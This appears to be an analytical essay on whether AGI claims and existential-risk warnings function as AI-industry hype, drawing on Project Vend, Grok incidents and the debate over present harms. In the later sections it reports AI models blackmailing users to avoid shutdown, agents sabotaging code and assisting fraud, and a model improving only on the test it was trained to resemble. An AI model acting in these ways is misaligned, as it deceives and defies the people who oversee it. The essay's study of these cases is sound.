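Altman's loss of humility is weak evidence of hype on its own, because the products changed too. ChatGPT was very limited in 2022, but Altman would have been wrong to describe OpenAI's models that way in 2026. A better test is to compare each statement with what the models could do at the time. On that test, "the takeoff has started" looks bold for June 2025, the month in which Anthropic reported that its model could not make a profit selling goods from a fridge. However, takeoff is chiefly a claim about the speed of AI research,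 and a model can speed up programming even if it runs a shop badly.

### How talk of AGI can pay

Talk of AGI can attract investment by enlarging the market that investors imagine. In a passage that Willison (2025) posted, the writer Cory Doctorow says AI companies tell investors that employers will replace workers with AI, keep half of each salary and pay the other half to the AI company. For a worker earning $80,000, that would be $40,000 a year, compared with $2,400 a year from a chatbot subscription at $200 a month. An investor who expects AI to replace workers can therefore justify paying far more for the company than one who expects it to help them.

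Claims that AGI is near can also help with recruitment. In late June 2025, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was hiring a superintelligence team, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that "Missionaries will beat mercenaries." Neuron Makers' *The Talent War* puts the price of a single researcher at that time in nine figures. A company that doesn't want to match such offers can appeal to its mission instead, and the mission is more attractive if AGI seems close. About two weeks later Gravestein published *Missionaries vs. Mercenaries*, apparently echoing the memo. He subtitled it "OpenAI needs to become the next Meta", presenting the company Altman had cast as the mercenary as OpenAI's model.

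OpenAI had a more specific reason to suggest that AGI was near. Its agreement with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, so OpenAI had more bargaining power if AGI seemed close. Siegler, in *Super Ultra Megaintelligence™*, considers the labels AGI and superintelligence mostly marketing, but suspects that this clause was also behind some of the strategy. Microsoft had the opposite incentive because it stood to lose from an early declaration of AGI. If the contract is a reason to discount OpenAI's optimism, it is also a reason to discount Microsoft's scepticism.

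Gravestein links hype to money in more general terms than Doctorow, who makes the argument about investors, or Siegler, who makes the one about the Microsoft contract. He borrows Floridi and Nobre's charge about financial motives, and in his subtitle about "marketing-speak" he raises the possibility that companies exploit confusion when they sell agents.

A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Drug companies profit when people believe their drugs work, so regulators require trials rather than assume every drug is useless. Altman already had a product to sell in 2022 when he called it incredibly limited, so the motive alone cannot explain what he says.

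Project Vend shows why a company's commercial interest isn't enough reason to dismiss its claims. Anthropic sells Claude, so it had an incentive to predict in June 2025 that the shop's failures could be fixed. By December, the prediction had proved largely right about ordinary trading, though not about customers who set out to trick Claude. Anthropic also published the blue blazer and tungsten cube incidents, which it had a commercial reason to keep quiet. Gravestein has a commercial interest too, because his employer sells the modest kind of customer-service AI he recommends. That is a reason to check his examples closely, and the one about the shop holds up.

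### Agents and the AGI claim

The second phase of Project Vend partly answers Gravestein's question about agents. Anthropic reports that Claudius found suppliers, set prices that left a margin and completed sales. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered the T-shirts, hats and other branded goods employees requested. Many of these earned a decent profit, and the most popular was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave them in-house. A chatbot that only answers questions can do none of this, so the word "agent" describes a real difference.

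But the agents still needed a lot of human support. People had to deliver the goods, stack the shelves, and step in when customers got the agents into trouble. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, an employee persuaded Claudius, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius then announced that a member of staff had become the real chief executive, and the people overseeing the experiment had to restore Seymour Cash to the job.

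Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Helpfulness makes a chatbot pleasant to use, but it costs a shopkeeper money. Someone who judged the model by its conversation could therefore expect it to manage the shop better than it did, so Gravestein's warning about fluency also applies to judging whether a model can do a job.

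Claudius improved at tasks where it could look up the answer, such as checking a supplier's price and delivery time online or using the inventory software to see what the shop had paid. It had no comparable way to find out whether a customer was telling the truth. Many jobs involve both kinds of problem, so a company can get value from an agent and still be unable to let it deal with customers unsupervised.

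The trials are only partial evidence about AGI. Under OpenAI's Charter, AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and an AI shopkeeper that needs protection from its customers does not outperform a competent person at that job. But performance at one job cannot settle a claim about most work, and Anthropic's trials used models older than GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman linked to AGI. Astra has the top score on the simulated test, but Anthropic cautions that simulations have limits.

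The trials are also evidence against dismissing agents as marketing. Agents were a real innovation that companies oversold, at least on the timing, and Gravestein's January 2025 subtitle was wrong if it implied that they had to be either innovation or marketing. He was not hostile to the technology itself. In May 2025, a few weeks before his essay on Claude's shop, he published *The Age Of Abundance*, arguing in its subtitle that three global trends "suggest we need more automation, not less". Someone who holds that view can welcome a program that runs a shop and still object when a company calls the model behind it a general intelligence.

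## Whether talk of existential risk feeds the hype

AI companies promise benefits, but some of their executives have also warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Altman and others signed a 2023 statement that began, as Schneier quotes it in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Existential risk includes both extinction and other permanent, drastic losses of humanity's future.

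Critics suspect that warnings of existential risk are themselves hype. They claim that the warnings advertise a product by making it sound powerful, draw attention from the harm AI already does, and strengthen the companies that issue them. Gravestein comes closest to the subject in *Religion 2.0* and *We Are Living In The Age of Science-Fiction*, but he makes none of these three claims in either essay and does not mention the 2023 statement.

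### Gravestein on believers and doomers

*Religion 2.0* groups the futurist Ray Kurzweil with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky because all three believe AGI is inevitable. Kurzweil looks forward to immortal, software-based humans, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky are best known for warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Gravestein does not discuss that difference because he is interested in their certainty. He compares the optimists' future, with no scarcity and no death, to heaven.

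In the essay, Gravestein brings up the danger of AI mainly through an anecdote from The Atlantic. Sutskever commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that does not meet people's objectives, and burned it at a retreat for OpenAI's leaders. Gravestein presents this as a ritual. It is poor evidence that talk of danger is advertising, since the audience already worked for the company.

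In the 2025 essay, Gravestein discusses the "AI doomers" Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He writes that they imagine superintelligence "more like an evil monster" and compares their outlook to that of H. P. Lovecraft, whose story *The Call of Cthulhu* (1928) is about such a creature.

The monster comparison captures the mood, but it doesn't answer the usual argument for existential risk, which doesn't require an evil machine. Quanta Magazine describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions with the front bumper, so the Roomba always drove backwards. This followed the instructions but defeated their purpose. Many alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, fear the same mistake in a machine powerful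 enough to threaten humanity.

Gravestein says some people "genuinely believe superintelligence is nigh", and cites works including *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress towards it. Sincere belief can still help a company sell something, but he doesn't make that argument here.

He is much blunter about the safety of existing models. On 26 June 2025 he published *Character Training As An Alignment Technique Is Deeply Flawed*. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* quotes Anthropic's description of character training as a stage meant to give Claude traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Anthropic found that Claude behaved better in situations unlike its training material after training on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about its constitution, which sets out the values it should have. These results count against the sweeping verdict in Gravestein's title.

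*The Most Unaligned AI In The World* appeared three weeks later, with the subtitle "Grok 4 is a deeply unsafe model." Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. PolitiFact reported that Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X earlier that month and that xAI took it offline for a time. According to Fortune (2025), xAI traced another failure to web searches. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

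Gravestein therefore applies the vocabulary of AI safety to a product on sale. He also uses "unaligned" in the Lovecraft passage, for a dangerously powerful AI that nobody has built. He does not say how the two uses are related, but his titles from that summer show that he can call a model unsafe without predicting that it will kill everyone.

### Warnings as advertising

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue against AGI talk in *The Myth of AGI* (2025), which describes two versions of one belief. In one, a machine with the right values brings limitless abundance, and in the other, a superintelligence wipes people out. Both assume that someone will build an enormously powerful machine, so a warning can impress people as much as a promise. Hanna and Bender also call AGI a way for technology magnates to "avoid accountability" while collecting billions in investment.

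Hanna and Bender mention the same "Feel the AGI!" chants as Gravestein and make a similar comparison with religion. He thinks AI appeals to people because the decline of religion has left a gap in their lives, while Hanna and Bender ask who profits from the belief and what social or political problems it helps to cover up.

Musk's presentation of Grok 4 in July 2025 is a good example for critics who say talk of existential risk feeds the hype. He called it "the smartest AI in the world" and then asked, "Will this be bad or good for humanity?" Fortune (2025) reports that he expected the answer to be good, but would want to be alive to see it either way. The question made the boast sound grander. However, Musk has called AI an existential threat since 2014, long before he had Grok to sell, so he cannot have invented the warning to promote Grok.

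Anthropic provides a less theatrical case. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models from across the industry, including Claude, would blackmail a user to avoid a shutdown. In a remark posted by Willison (2026), a member of the company's alignment team later said the purpose of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make the risk feel real. The team designed the exercise to persuade policymakers rather than customers. Evidence that a model would blackmail users is unlikely to help sell it to a business such as a bank.

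An investor might react differently, because a machine that could threaten humanity could presumably also do a great deal of paid work. The claim that warnings work as advertising is therefore more plausible for investors than for ordinary buyers. But the examples above don't show that warnings make investors value AI companies more highly, as the claim requires.

The fear is also much older than the companies. The Dayton Jewish Observer's *What, if not golems?* recounts that in 1965 the Weizmann Institute in Israel dedicated a computer called Golem Aleph, a name suggested by Gershom Scholem, a scholar of Jewish mysticism. A golem is a clay creature that a charm brings to life. The Washington Examiner's *What we can learn about AI from Jewish myth* quotes Scholem's warning that it might "outgrow that control and develop destructive potentialities". Apprich quotes Scholem's parting wish to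 the machine and its creator: "Develop peacefully and don't destroy the world." Gravestein also mentions golems in *Religion 2.0*, saying that their stories explored the dangers of creating life.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the modern argument to a wide public in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. So companies did not invent the fear, though they could still have used it.

Several people have made personal sacrifices to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 partly so that he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI the next year and refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement, although he stood to lose about $2 million. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, but they want companies to stop building the technology, which would be ruinous for the industry. A sales motive is therefore a poor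 explanation for why these people hold their views, though their forecasts could still be wrong.

Marcus distrusts the hype but also fears the technology. He ridiculed the claim that GPT-4 was an early AGI, yet in 2025 he raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*. His reasons included Musk's apparent ease with that prospect, the near absence of regulation, and xAI's inability to stop Grok "spewing invective". A warning based partly on a company's failure to control its chatbot does little to promote the product.

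Journalists can also make a warning more dramatic than its signatories intended. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the 2023 statement although he doesn't think AI poses a risk of extinction. He took it to mean that AI deserved serious attention, much as pandemics do, and the headlines about extinction surprised him. The statement did mention extinction, so reporters had good reason to print the word, but a signature is weak evidence that the signatory expects humanity to die out.

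### Attention to present harms

James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the strongest version of the distraction claim in a late 2025 essay for Noema. He argues that while people debate whether AGI might eliminate humanity, they are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements are dictated by an algorithm, or the Palestinian whose neighbourhood is targeted by automated weapons, and that such realities "dissolve into background noise". Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes the essay at length.

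Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens to ordinary readers. In three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more throughout.

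This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction must displace fear of discrimination or misinformation. It is less informative about the effects of years of coverage, or about people who have to choose between the two concerns, such as legislators with limited time or foundations with limited money. O'Sullivan is mostly concerned with choices of this kind. He complains that as money flows towards AGI, too little goes to other approaches, such as modest, locally governed systems for health care and farming.

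Hoes and Gilardi measured what people worried about, so their experiments do not settle the advertising claim, which concerns how capable people think the products are and whether they would buy them or invest in the companies. Someone who becomes more afraid of catastrophe may well come to think AI is more powerful, which is what a cynical advertiser would want.

Researchers do compete over which risks matter most. Häggström (2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who found on joining OpenAI that the people working on "AI ethics" and "AI safety" "despise each other". In a podcast discussion transcribed by Podchaser, the journalist Ezra Klein describes one side as thinking that doomers, "wittingly or not", feed a hype system that sends money to a handful of companies. The other side replies that algorithmic bias is a small problem compared with the death of everyone. People who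 accept that reply will give present harms a lower priority, so talk of existential risk can distract specialists even if it doesn't distract newspaper readers.

Governments have, however, acted on present harms. By early January 2026, users were asking Grok for sexualised or "nudifying" images nearly 6,700 times an hour, according to Common Sense Media (2026). Several governments opened investigations and others banned the service. By then, talk of extinction had lost much of its audience. According to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026), people "moved on" to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. If so, convenience may have distracted more people from AI's harms than fear of extinction did.

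### Who gains from a warning

A company can benefit from a warning if the proposed remedy favours it. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to require revocable government licences for sufficiently capable models, according to Zvi's *AI #12*. A rich company can afford a licence more easily than a new competitor can. But a regulator could also refuse or withdraw OpenAI's licence, and licensing is an ordinary response to dangerous products, so the request doesn't prove that Altman was trying to keep rivals out.

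A warning can also make a company look like the right one to trust with the technology. O'Sullivan thinks Altman casts OpenAI as "humanity's champion", building a godlike intelligence in order to restrain it. In *Religion 2.0*, Gravestein quotes a passage by Altman that fits this description. Altman predicts conflict if two species both want to dominate the planet, and concludes that merging with the machines is "probably our best-case scenario". AI companies would supply that remedy. Gravestein uses the passage to show what form AGI might take, and draws no conclusion about OpenAI's power.

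Fear can have this effect even when nobody is scheming. Gregory argues in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* that the people most worried about AI safety became the ones accelerating towards AGI. Anyone who expects a rival to build a dangerous machine has a reason to build it first and more carefully. Each company that thinks this way gives the others more reason to hurry.

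Other warnings could harm the leading company. In a 2023 open letter, the signatories asked all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Spinellis objected in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a pause would mainly hold back OpenAI and let its competitors catch up, including many that employed signatories. If he was right, some signatories had a commercial interest in the warning that conflicted with OpenAI's.

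Some AI companies oppose the warnings outright. Critics of one such company, Mechanize, say its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, its founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer too little evidence for the claim in their book's title. The founders would have little reason to attack such warnings if they thought them good for business.

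Hanna and Bender add that the promise of AGI, rather than the threat, helped motivate a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later removed. If a critic counts both licensing and deregulation as proof that warnings serve the industry, no outcome could count against the claim. It is more useful to ask what each warning's author wants governments to do and which companies would gain from it.

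### Misbehaving agents in 2026

By October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to a count by Fortune. Working systems took these actions, so the cases are much better evidence of present risk than hypothetical scenarios or warnings. They also make it hard to dismiss all talk of AI acting outside its instructions as marketing. The count shows little about how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI chose which cases to publish and the count doesn't include tasks that went well.

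Lynch and colleagues describe controlled tests in which frontier models working as autonomous agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. As in the incidents at OpenAI, the models did what the people responsible for them did not want, the kind of failure that alignment researchers have long predicted.

To cause extinction, a system would need the means to kill or permanently disempower everyone, and would have to keep pursuing a harmful course while people tried to stop it. An agent that oversteps its instructions on one task demonstrates neither. But the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about more capable systems, and companies could make the warning signs harder to see. For example, when Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas resembling those in its own test, the model misbehaved less on that test but no less on separate audits.
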